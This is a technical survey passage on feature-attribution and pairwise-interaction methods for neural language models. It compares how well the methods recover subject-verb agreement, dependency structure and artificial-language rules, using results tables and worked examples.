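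A bag-of-words model can't solve subject-verb agreement in general, because "the key near the cabinets" and "the cabinets near the key" contain the same words but need different verbs. A model that gets both right must use sentence structure or a stand-in for it, such as making the verb agree with the first noun. Unlike models trained on planted tokens, these models learned the rule from ordinary text, and researchers know which verb is correct but not how the model chooses it.

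### Finding the subject in small recurrent networks

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) used subject-verb agreement to compare attribution methods. They trained an LSTM, a GRU and a "quasi-recurrent" version of each, which computes its gates from a few neighbouring words at a time. All four had 50 hidden units and learned to predict whether the verb in a Wikipedia sentence was singular or plural. For about 1.4 million correct predictions, a method scored a hit if the word it scored highest was the subject.

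| Method | GRU | LSTM | Quasi-GRU | Quasi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 48% | 63% | 23% | 19% |
| Gradient × input | 81% | 73% | 62% | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 90% | 78% | 87% | 84% |
| Omission | 81% | 79% | 81% | 80% |
| Occlusion | 91% | 86% | 85% | 86% |
| LRP, no relevance to gates | 90% | 86% | 90% | 91% |
| DeepLIFT | 91% | 85% | 90% | 91% |
| LIMSSE | 62% | 67% | 62% | 63% |
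| Always the last word | 66% | 66% | 67% | 67% |
| Random word | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

Omission deletes a word instead of replacing it with a baseline. DeepLIFT works like LRP but passes back the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and for a baseline.

Always choosing the word directly before the verb, as in the last-word row, scores 66% without looking at the network, because the subject stood there in two thirds of the sentences. Gradient × input did only slightly better than that on the LSTM and worse on the quasi-recurrent networks. LRP also found subjects farther from the verb. It scored 86% on the LSTM, so even if it was right in every sentence where the subject came directly before the verb, it must have found the subject in at least 59% of the others. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 21% for gradient × input.

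Poerner and colleagues also counted how often, in about 20,000 wrong predictions, the top-ranked word had the grammatical number that the network had predicted. It did in 52% to 63% of cases for LRP and 34% to 46% for gradient × input. Poerner and colleagues warn that the subject is not always the only clue. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" already suggests a plural, so a map that ranks it first may be accurate but still counts as a miss.

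### Substrings instead of random words

From "the keys to the cabinet", LIME's random masking might keep only "the", "to" and "cabinet". Poerner and colleagues considered this bag-of-words sampling unsuitable for networks that respect word order, and proposed a variant called LIMSSE. It draws 3,000 random stretches of one to six consecutive words, runs the network on each stretch $Z_n$ and fits one weight per position:

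$$\hat{v} = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{n} \big(z_n \cdot v - f(Z_n)\big)^2$$

Here $z_n$ has a 1 at each position inside the stretch and a 0 elsewhere. The network always receives words next to their real neighbours, but the explanation is still a sum of separate word weights.

LIMSSE was the best method in most tests where a short phrase is enough to determine the answer, such as identifying the topic of a text. On agreement, it did no better than choosing the last word. A six-word sample can't contain a longer dependency, and many shorter samples leave out the subject. When the network's input is only "to the cabinet", "cabinet" is the only noun, so the fitted model treats it as evidence for a singular verb. In a long sentence about "information", LIMSSE highlighted singular nouns regardless of their role. The samples preserve word order, but that doesn't help if they rarely include both the subject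 and the attractor.

### Why one word and not another

The networks in that experiment had only two possible answers. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of words, and much of the evidence for "are" is simply evidence for a verb. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, therefore explain why a model predicts a target word $y_t$ instead of a specific alternative $y_f$. Their contrastive version of gradient × input is

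$$S^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big] \cdot x_i$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a word. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so this equals the ordinary score for the target minus the ordinary score for the alternative. Suppose "cabinet" contributes 2.0 to "are" and 2.3 to "is", while "keys" contributes 1.5 and 0.2. The ordinary map for "are" ranks "cabinet" first. The contrastive map gives "cabinet" −0.3 and "keys" +1.3.

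Yin and Neubig tested this on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. They chose 12 sets of pairs covering five phenomena: subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement, pronoun-antecedent agreement, the kinds of noun that a verb allows, and words such as "ever" that need a negative context. For each set they defined which word should matter and calculated its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the word always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The table gives some results for gradient × input on GPT-2.

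| Test | Average distance in words | Random scores | Ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after a distractor ("a sketch of lights doesn't") | 3.94 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Pronoun gender ("Katherine can't help herself") | 2.94 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Verb close to a regular subject | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Noun after a determiner ("that grocery store") | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

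Ordinary maps usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction. This succeeds only when the relevant word is adjacent, which explains why ordinary scores were worse than random ones on the distractor sentences. The contrastive maps improved on ordinary maps most where the relevant word was far away. The pattern was less consistent on GPT-Neo, another language model. There, the contrast raised the result for distractor sentences from 0.43 to 0.59 but lowered the result for pronoun gender from 0.79 to 0.75.

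Contrasting the two verbs changes the question, but the method still gives a linear approximation with one score per word. The advantage is that evidence shared by both verbs no longer hides the evidence for grammatical number.

### Number and gender across architectures

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, isolated the grammatical choice differently, by replacing each language model's last layer with a small classifier that predicts only the number of the next verb or the gender of the next pronoun. They compared gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on an LSTM, a quasi-recurrent network and a Transformer. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, 30 in this study.

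The tests for number used newspaper text and constructed sentences with attractors. The tests for gender used coreference, the relation between a pronoun and the person it refers to. One set of gender tests came from real documents, and the other contained constructed sentences such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because". A map counted as plausible if its highest-scoring noun matched the predicted number or gender.

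| Model and method | Number: newspaper | Number: constructed | Gender: documents | Gender: constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient × input | 45% | 30% | 29% | 40% |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 78% | 95% | 80% | 98% |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 82% | 89% | 59% | 88% |
| Transformer, gradient × input | 55% | 72% | 67% | 78% |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 84% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 73% | 85% | 83% | 81% |

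High plausibility on this test is not evidence of syntactic knowledge. On the constructed number sentences, the three models predicted the correct number only 56% to 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Yet the LSTM's SmoothGrad maps passed in 95% of cases both when the prediction was right and when it was wrong. They highlighted a noun whose number matched the prediction, even if it was the wrong noun, as a faithful map of a model with poor syntax should.

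In real text, a map can also pass the test by ranking the wrong noun first when the model's prediction is right. For example, a small Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb after "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". All three methods gave the highest score to "recovery", which is singular but is not the subject.

Ding and Koehn measured faithfulness as stability. They swapped nouns for others of the same number or gender, such as "nun" for "woman", and correlated the attribution scores before and after the swap. In the constructed gender sentences, either pronoun is acceptable, so no prediction counts as correct. On the LSTM, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.74 for predictions of both the correct number and a feminine pronoun. SmoothGrad, which had produced more plausible maps, reached 0.48 and 0.56. On the Transformer, SmoothGrad was more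 stable than integrated gradients, at 0.60 and 0.78.

They also compared each model's maps with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. The correlations were mostly lower, at no more than 0.55 for the LSTM. But stability measures faithfulness only indirectly. A smaller network may reach the same answers by a different computation, in which case its maps should differ. A method would also be perfectly stable if it didn't depend on the model and always gave the highest scores to the same positions.

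### Defaults that no word accounts for

A language model can predict the correct verb form without relying on the subject. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) applied a generalised form of contextual decomposition to an LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia. They recalculated its predictions from the subject's contribution alone, then from the gates' bias terms ($b$ in the LSTM equations) without the nouns' grammatical number. The table gives the accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet".

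| Subject, other noun | Full model | Subject only | Constants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| Singular, plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
| Plural, singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% |

The constants almost always produced a singular verb. The model predicts the singular by default and the plural only when the input provides evidence for it. Frequency alone doesn't explain this default, since the plural forms of the test verbs occurred more than five times as often in the training text.

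The same thing happened with gender. The full model preferred "he" in only 1.2% of sentences about two women, such as a bride and a mother, but in 84.6% of sentences with two stereotypically female job titles. The constants alone preferred "he" in every sentence.

Tests that expect the subject to have the highest score are harder to interpret when a model favors one verb form by default. Gradient × input gives no score to constant terms. Integrated gradients explain only the change from a baseline, so if the model already predicts a singular verb from the baseline, a singular subject adds little. A low score for "key" in "the key to the cabinets is" may therefore be accurate, even though the test counts it as an error.

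*Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a subject contributes more to the correct verb form than to the wrong one. It compared an LSTM with a recurrent network that has an attention layer, in both English and Dutch. Results were similar across the two languages, but the architectures differed on plural subjects, which in some cases contributed more to the singular verb.

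### Relevance and gradients in Transformers

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* provides a larger agreement test, with 29,000 natural sentences and contrastive scores. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens when the model chose the correct verb.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
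| Gradient norm | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient × input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| LRP, relevance split equally | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 87% | 69% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |

ALTI-Logit divides the output score among the tokens layer by layer, treating the attention weights as constants. Gradient × input was no better than random on GPT-2. An equal split between multiplied signals was the best rule on Llama, although an equal split between gate and signal had failed on LSTMs trained to subtract. The paper does not explain why the results differ between model families, so a method that works on one family needs to be tested again on another.

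An earlier benchmark mistakenly counted the first subject in the sentence as correct, even if the verb belonged to another clause. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 on that benchmark and 0.81 on the corrected data. The increase hints that its maps do not merely favour the first subject, because the correction should then have lowered the score. However, the new benchmark also removed invalid and trivial sentences, so the correction may not explain the whole increase.

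Recent work applies the same kind of score to neurons. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used relevance patching, a method also tested on agreement in *RelP* (2025), to study Pythia models during training. The score of neuron $n$ is its activation times a gradient, averaged over sentences:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[v_n \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial v_n}\right], \qquad m = \log \frac{p(\text{correct verb})}{p(\text{wrong verb})}$$

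The nonlinear parts keep their current values while the gradient is calculated, much as in Golden's exact linear maps. Yao and colleagues treat the scores as hypotheses. To test these, they replaced the activations of high-scoring neurons with average values, or with values from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, and measured the change in the model's preference between "is" and "are". In the 1-billion-parameter model, 18 neurons and one attention head captured the main route by which information about the subject's number reaches the verb. The same components also worked in sentences with relative clauses and in Wikipedia text.

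This is stronger evidence than an attribution map alone, because the interventions changed the model's behaviour. But the sentence pairs used to find the neurons differed only in the subject's grammatical number, so the search was for components that carry that number, not for whatever makes the model choose "keys" over "cabinet" as the subject.

Good results on agreement don't necessarily carry over to other tasks. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared gradient × input with integrated gradients for selecting attention heads and other components. The two methods scored within 0.04 of each other on all four agreement tests, but on addition gradient × input scored 0.14 and integrated gradients scored 1.20.

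### Whether syntax picked out the subject

A high score on the subject is evidence that the model used that word, but it doesn't explain why the model used it instead of another noun. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, came closer to answering this question by relating attributions to accuracy across ten sentence types. Hao studied the same LSTM as Jumelet and colleagues and applied LRP to the difference between the scores of the two verb forms.

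| Sentence type | Accuracy | Subject has the largest score |
|---|---|---|
| "The senators laugh" | 100% | 65% |
| "The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs" | 84% | 32% |
| "The customer that hates the dancer laughs" | 87% | 46% |
| "The officers that the parents hate laugh" | 69% | 16% |
| "The farmers smile and swim" | 99% | 25% |

Over all ten types, the correlation between the two measures was 0.65. Hao concluded that the model matches verbs with their subjects instead of relying on accidental regularities. One exception is "the officers that the parents hate laugh", where "parents" scored higher than the subject, "officers", even when the prediction was right. A low score on the subject can also be consistent with a sound strategy. In "the farmers smile and swim", for example, "smile" already shows that "swim" should be plural.

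Hao's model may also have used capitalisation as a substitute for syntax. Capitalising the first "The" raised accuracy from 65% to 84% on sentences with a prepositional phrase. Hao suspects that the capital letter helps the model guess which noun is the subject, because "The" occurs almost only at the start of a sentence. A model that used this cue would give the subject a high score without analysing the sentence. Hao therefore says the study does not show that LSTMs build hierarchical representations.

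Sentences with an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number, rule out the simplest alternative, that the model makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) compared the effects of the two nouns in an LSTM. It used integrated gradients with a baseline halfway between a noun's singular and plural embeddings, so that the score measured only the effect of the noun's number. The subject supported the correct verb in every sentence. A plural attractor after a singular subject supported the correct verb in only 23% of sentences, and a singular attractor after a plural subject did so in 6%.

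The subject and the attractor acted mainly through the same route in the network, but the attractor's effect was weaker. When Lu and colleagues blocked the attractor's route, accuracy rose from 74% to 94% for singular subjects and from 80% to 92% for plural ones. They took the results as evidence of general knowledge of agreement. But a cruder rule, an additive model with one weight per word and position, would produce a similar pattern of scores. Such a model might add 1 for a plural first noun and 0.4 for a plural later noun, and subtract the same amounts for singular nouns. "The keys to the cabinet" would then score 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and get a plural verb, with a positive score on the subject and a smaller negative one on the attractor.

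A pair of sentences that Poerner and colleagues mention can exclude such a model:

- "the children in the green house said that the big telescope ..."
- "the children in the green house who broke the big telescope ..."

The nouns are in the same positions, but the next verb agrees with "telescope" in the first sentence and with "children" in the second. Let $c$ be the amount by which an additive model's plural score rises when "child" becomes "children", and let $t$ be the amount by which it rises when "telescope" becomes "telescopes". After "said that", "child" with "telescopes" needs a plural verb and "children" with "telescope" needs a singular one, so $t$ must be greater than $c$. After "who broke", each pair needs the opposite verb, so $c$ must be greater than $t$, and no additive model can satisfy both conditions.

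A nonlinear bag-of-words model could still do so by reacting to "said" and "who", but it would fail on "the key near the cabinets" and its reversal. A model that handles both kinds of pair must use order and interactions. It might still rely on a few simple rules, such as ignoring any nouns before "said that", so testing for a general analysis of phrases would require deeper nesting. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tests models with up to 32 billion parameters on ungrammatical prompts such as "There key near the boxes", which are meant to make rules based on position fail. In this example, though, agreement with the first noun still gives the right answer.

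Errors caused by attractors are ambiguous too. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that they may reflect surface heuristics rather than a general rule. But people make similar errors, and *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) found that Transformers reliably predict the human pattern in sentences with prepositional phrases. An attribution map that gives "cabinet" some weight could therefore come from a model that has no grammar or from one that applies its grammar imperfectly.

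## Scores for pairs and groups of words

A network must use interactions between words to choose the right verb both after "the children in the green house said that the big telescope" and after the same words with "who broke" in place of "said that". Second-order methods add a score for every pair of words, adjacent or not, so a 20-word sentence gets 190 pair scores. Contextual decomposition can also isolate an interaction, but only within an unbroken phrase and only for certain types of network.

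### Second derivatives

A mixed second derivative measures how fast one entry of the gradient changes when a different number in the input changes:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are single numbers in the embeddings of two words. The Hessian matrix is the table of all second derivatives. In an additive model, where each word contributes separately, every mixed derivative between different words is zero.

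The model $f = g_1 + g_2(1 - 2m_1)$, which scores "not good" at −1 and "good not" at +1, has only one nonzero second derivative. The derivative with respect to $g_2$ is $1 - 2m_1$, and differentiating that with respect to $m_1$ gives −2. In "not good", $g_2$ is the sentiment value of "good" and $m_1$ is the negation value of "not". In "good not", the same two values are $g_1$ and $m_2$, and their mixed derivative is 0.

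The Hessian alone doesn't show this difference, because this model's Hessian is the same for every input. The entry for $m_1$ and $g_2$ is −2 in "good not" too, although both numbers are zero there. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, compared several interaction methods and used the squared second derivative as their plain Hessian score. Summed over all the embedding entries of the two words, this score is 4 for both phrases. Their other variant, Hessian × input, multiplies the second derivative by the input values, which gives $-2 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = -2$ for "not good" and 0 for "good not".

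Computing the full Hessian takes a lot of work, because a text of 14 tokens with 768 numbers per embedding has 10,752 input numbers and therefore about 116 million second derivatives. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) avoids writing out the matrix by multiplying it with random vectors of +1 and −1, which takes little more work than an ordinary gradient. However, its formula uses only the part of the Hessian that relates a token's embedding to itself. In the "not good" model that part is zero for both words, so the formula misses the interaction between them. The method then combines this curvature with two other measures into a single score per token.

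Second derivatives also vanish in networks built from ReLU units, which consist of flat pieces joined at corners. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, replace each ReLU with the smooth function

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big)$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The network needs no retraining. An LSTM doesn't need this replacement because its sigmoid and tanh functions are already smooth, but saturation can still push its second derivatives close to zero.

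### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues deal with saturation by applying integrated gradients to itself. The integrated-gradients score of one input number is itself a function of the whole input, so one can ask how much each of the other numbers contributed to it. For two different numbers this gives

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \!\! \int_0^1 \alpha\beta \, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j} \, d\alpha \, d\beta$$

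where $x'$ is the baseline. Each number also has a term of its own, which comes from applying the method twice to the same number:

$$\Gamma_{ii} = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \!\! \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha \, d\beta + (x_i - x'_i)^2 \int_0^1 \!\! \int_0^1 \alpha\beta \, \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2} \, d\alpha \, d\beta$$

with the derivatives taken at the same points as before.

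For "not good" with a zero-vector baseline, the mixed derivative is −2 everywhere and $\alpha\beta$ averages 1/4, so the pair term is −0.5. The derivative with respect to $g_2$ is $1 - 2\alpha\beta$, which averages +0.5, and the derivative with respect to $m_1$ is $-2\alpha\beta$, which averages −0.5. The second part of $\Gamma_{ii}$ is zero for both.

| Word | Own term | Pair term | Sum (integrated gradients) |
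|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| "good" | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The pair term appears twice because the influence of "not" on the score of "good" equals the influence of "good" on the score of "not". The four terms add up to −1, the model's output. The integrated-gradients score of 0 for "good" is therefore the sum of a positive term and a negative one. In "good not", the words' own terms are +1 for "good" and 0 for "not", and the pair term is 0.

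The same calculation can distinguish inputs that integrated gradients cannot. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on the exclusive-or function, which gives a large output only if exactly one of two features is on. The output is equally low with both features on and with both off, and integrated gradients gives the two cases identical scores. Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction when both are on and none when both are off. The plain Hessian gives no interaction in either case, because the network is saturated at all four possible inputs.

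However, the own terms in the table don't describe what the words do alone. In the model, "good" alone scores +1 and "not" alone scores 0. The interaction is −2, and integrated Hessians divides it equally among the four terms, so half of it goes to the words' own terms. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this leakage. They show it in a small Transformer that adds integers, where the method gives a minus sign its own score even though the sign has no effect until a number follows it.

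Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, argue that if a function consists purely of an interaction between two features, all other entries should be zero. For a pair, they separate the effects with the Möbius transform, which subtracts the effects of the smaller groups from that of the larger one:

$$m_{\{i,j\}} = f(\text{both}) - f(i \text{ only}) - f(j \text{ only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

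In the example this gives +1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −2 for the pair.

Baniecki and colleagues keep the gradient scores but avoid the leakage. To measure the influence of word $j$ on word $i$, they compute the attribution of $i$ with $j$ present and with $j$ masked, and average the difference over selections of the remaining words. The own term of $i$ is its score when every other word is masked. Integrated gradients gives "good" +1 alone and 0 after "not", so the influence of "not" on "good" is −1. The influence of "good" on "not" is also −1, and the own terms are +1 for "good" and 0 for "not". This procedure generalizes the comparison of "quite good" with "not good" and works with any attribution method that can run on masked inputs.

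Baniecki and colleagues used LRP scores in this way on the language model Gemma 3. For a prompt about a vegan recipe, the ordinary scores ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, while the pair scores picked out "honey" with "butter" and "is" with "vegan". They describe the language part of their work as a showcase of a few prompts, so it does not measure how often such pairs are right.

### Interactions among three or more words

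A phrase such as "not very good" may contain an interaction that no pair of its words accounts for. Butler and colleagues extended integrated gradients to groups of any size. They treat the attribution to feature $i$ as an operator $A_i$ that turns one function into another. Applying two operators gives the integrated Hessians, and applying three gives scores for triples:

$$a_i = A_i f, \qquad a_{ij} = A_i A_j f, \qquad a_{ijk} = A_i A_j A_k f$$

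Applying the operators in a different sequence gives the same scores. Summing $a_{ij}$ over all $j$ gives $a_i$, and summing all the scores of any one order gives the change in output from the baseline. In an additive model, every score between different features is zero, so a nonzero score between two different features, if calculated exactly, rules out an additive model with one weight per word and position.

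They tested the theory on a function of eight inputs that adds two products of three inputs, one product of two inputs and two single inputs. They fitted a statistical model to 500 noisy samples of this function, and the model's pair and triple scores matched the function's known interactions. But the leakage grows with the size of the group. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with a baseline of zero, each operator multiplies the function by 1/3, so all 27 combinations of the three indices receive an equal share. Only six of them contain three different features, so less than a quarter of a pure three-way interaction goes to the triple. The rest goes to entries that repeat a feature. The product also produces nonzero scores for each pair, although the function contains no separate interaction between any two of the inputs.

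### Removing two words at once

Other methods need no derivatives and only run the network on altered inputs. Group ablation, as Jumelet and Zuidema define it, replaces two words with a baseline and records the drop in output:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i \text{ and } j)$$

Group ablation takes $n(n-1)/2$ model runs to score every pair of words in a sentence of $n$ words, plus one run on the original sentence. It measures the total effect of each pair, although it is classed as an interaction method. In an additive model that gives two words weights of 2 and 3, the pair's score is 5, even though the words don't interact.

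The Shapley interaction index removes the separate effects. It measures how much the effect of one word changes when the other is present, and averages this over every selection $S$ of the remaining words:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 2)!}{(n-1)!} \Big[ f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S) \Big]$$

$N$ is the set of all words, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ remain. With two words there is nothing to average, so the result is the Möbius interaction. The following table compares the scores for the pair in the two phrases.

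| Method | "not good" | "good not" |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Hessian, added up over embedding entries | 4 | 4 |
| Hessian × input | −2 | 0 |
| Integrated Hessians, each of the two pair terms | −0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | −2 | 0 |
| Group ablation | −1 | +1 |

Computing the Shapley index exactly requires running the model on every possible selection from the $n$ words. That takes $2^n$ runs, which is 16,384 for 14 words and about a million for 20. Sampling reduces the number of runs, but Janizek and colleagues estimated that a version with 200 samples would still take about 1,000 hours to score all pairs in 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. Integrated Hessians was slower than the other methods for small inputs but scaled better, because it can compute the second derivatives in parallel.

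Using only one selection $S$ requires less computation. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) keeps all other features at their actual values, so each pair needs only four outputs. It also reduces the number of pairs by screening features one at a time and then testing only the 12 that interact most. The result describes the interaction in this particular sentence, whereas the Shapley index also averages over sentences with many words missing.

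### What the sign of a pair score means

Janizek and colleagues compared two sentiment models on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, including those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad". The pair scores help explain why only DistilBERT classified the sentence correctly.

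Other interactions have little to do with grammar. When a review contained several negative adjectives, DistilBERT's pair scores for those adjectives were positive. Janizek and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that one more negative adjective adds little once a review is clearly negative. Even a linear bag-of-words model behaves this way if its output is a probability. Suppose "dull" and "slow" each have a weight of −2. The probability of "positive" is 0.50 with neither word, 0.12 with one and 0.02 with both, so the interaction is 0.02 − 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.50 = +0.28. The interaction is zero when computed on the sum of the weights, before that sum is converted to a probability.

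*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested how well the sign of a pair score identifies a planted rule. If either of two words is enough for a decision, the second adds nothing and the score should be negative. If the decision needs both, the score should be positive. Scores computed by running the model on both words, on each alone and on neither had the correct sign in 98% to 100% of cases. Scores based on probabilities worked best for rules that need both words, while log-odds, which undo the conversion to a probability, helped with rules that need only one.

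A negative interaction doesn't necessarily indicate negation. "Not good" has an interaction of −2 in the worked example, but repetition can also produce a negative value. If "great" and "excellent" each raise a score to its maximum of 1, their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Distinguishing reversal from repetition requires the word scores and the total output.

### Recovering the rules of artificial languages

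Jumelet and Zuidema tested whether pair scores recover rules that a network must have learned. They trained LSTMs with 20 hidden units to distinguish valid strings from strings with one changed symbol, and kept only those that reached 100% accuracy on training and test data. In one language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" is not. In another, round and square brackets must nest correctly.

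Their measure is the average relative rank. For each symbol $i$ with a partner $j$, they ranked all the pair scores of $i$ from 0 for the lowest to $N - 1$ for the highest, where $N$ is the length of the string:

$$\text{average relative rank} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{I}} \frac{R_i(j)}{N - 1}$$

$\mathcal{I}$ is the set of pairs that the rule connects, and $R_i(j)$ is the rank of $j$ among the scores of $i$. A value of 1 means the true partner always ranks first, and random scores give about 0.5. The last three rows come from a test on English sentences.

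| Task | Baseline | Group ablation | Shapley interaction | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two symbols | Zero vectors | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| First two symbols | Valid strings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First two symbols | Corrupted strings | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Nested brackets | Zero vectors | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Nested brackets | Other bracket type | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
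| Nested brackets | Valid strings | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Nested brackets | Symbols that fit the rest | 0.96 | 0.99 | – |
| Dependency trees | Zero vectors | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Dependency trees | Padding tokens | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Dependency trees | Random words by frequency | 0.52 | 0.71 | – |

The plain Hessian, which has no baseline, reached 0.93 on the first two symbols but 0.41 on brackets. Hessian × input reached 0.66 on the first two symbols and 0.54 on brackets.

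The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of method. The best baseline for brackets swaps each bracket for the other type but keeps it opening or closing, so "(" becomes "[" and ")" becomes "]". The string "([])" shows how this helps identify matching brackets. A valid string counts as 1 and an invalid one as 0. Replacing both outer brackets gives "[[]]", which is valid, while replacing only one makes the string invalid, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Replacing both opening brackets gives "[(])", which is invalid, so their interaction is only 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, lower than that of the matching pair.

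But this baseline encodes the rule itself, as Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for English. The Shapley index did almost as well, at 0.99, with replacements drawn to fit the remaining symbols, a method that requires only a model of the data. On a third language, made up of palindromes, the Shapley index again reached 1.00 with suitable baselines, while integrated Hessians reached at most 0.69.

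Perfect accuracy on the bracket task is weaker evidence than it seems, because a nonlinear bag-of-words model could solve the task by counting brackets, without tracking how they nest. Changing one bracket in a valid string always leaves unequal numbers of "(" and ")" or of "[" and "]".

The pair scores supply the missing evidence that the LSTM did not merely count brackets. In "()()", a counting model must give the first bracket the same pair score with both closing brackets, because swapping them changes nothing. The LSTM's relative rank of 1.00 means that the matching bracket always ranked first. Pair scores from a single string can therefore rule out a bag-of-words model here. Different scores for two copies of a word can do the same in an ordinary attribution map. Fading memory could also make a neighbouring bracket stand out, but it would not make the outer brackets in "([])" stand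 out as a pair, because they are the furthest apart.

### Dependency trees in English

Jumelet and Zuidema then trained RoBERTa on CoLA to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, its parent. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", for example, "sugar" depends on "mixed". The researchers measured how highly each word's interaction with its parent ranked. They used sentences of at most 14 tokens so that they could calculate the Shapley index exactly.

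Group ablation reached 0.76 and the Shapley index 0.75, both well above chance, while Integrated Hessians reached only 0.52 to 0.58. Zero vectors were among the best baselines here, although they were a poor baseline for brackets. Whether the scores matched the tree was only weakly correlated with the model's judgement of acceptability (0.14).

Jumelet and Zuidema give two possible reasons why the results differ from those on the artificial languages. One is that a method's performance on those languages may not predict its performance on a large model, which they call the "Attribution Generalisation" problem and consider unsolved. The other is that the artificial languages are a good guide, but RoBERTa uses dependency links less than expected. No one knows which pairs RoBERTa should connect, so a low rank could result from a bad method or from a network that works differently.

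A value above 0.5 is also not yet evidence of syntax, because a word and its parent are often close together. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured how much this matters in BERT and GPT-2. They masked two words separately and together and compared the resulting changes in the model's predictions:

$$\frac{\lVert f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i) - f(x \text{ without } j) + f(x \text{ without both}) \rVert}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

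Interactions were weaker when the two words were further apart and when the pair was further from the word the model was predicting. Singhvi and colleagues infer that the models treat distant context as a bag of words. This inference is somewhat too strong, since weak interactions are also compatible with an additive model that gives each position its own weights.

They then compared only pairs at the same distances. Where the remaining correlations were statistically significant, words with fewer dependency links between them always interacted more strongly. The correlations were stronger in BERT than in GPT-2. Words within idioms such as "break a leg" also often interacted more than other pairs. These results are better evidence that interactions follow sentence structure than the average rank for RoBERTa, because distance alone can't explain them. But words that depend on each other may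 also be related in meaning, which alone could make them interact.

### Finding a few interactions in long texts

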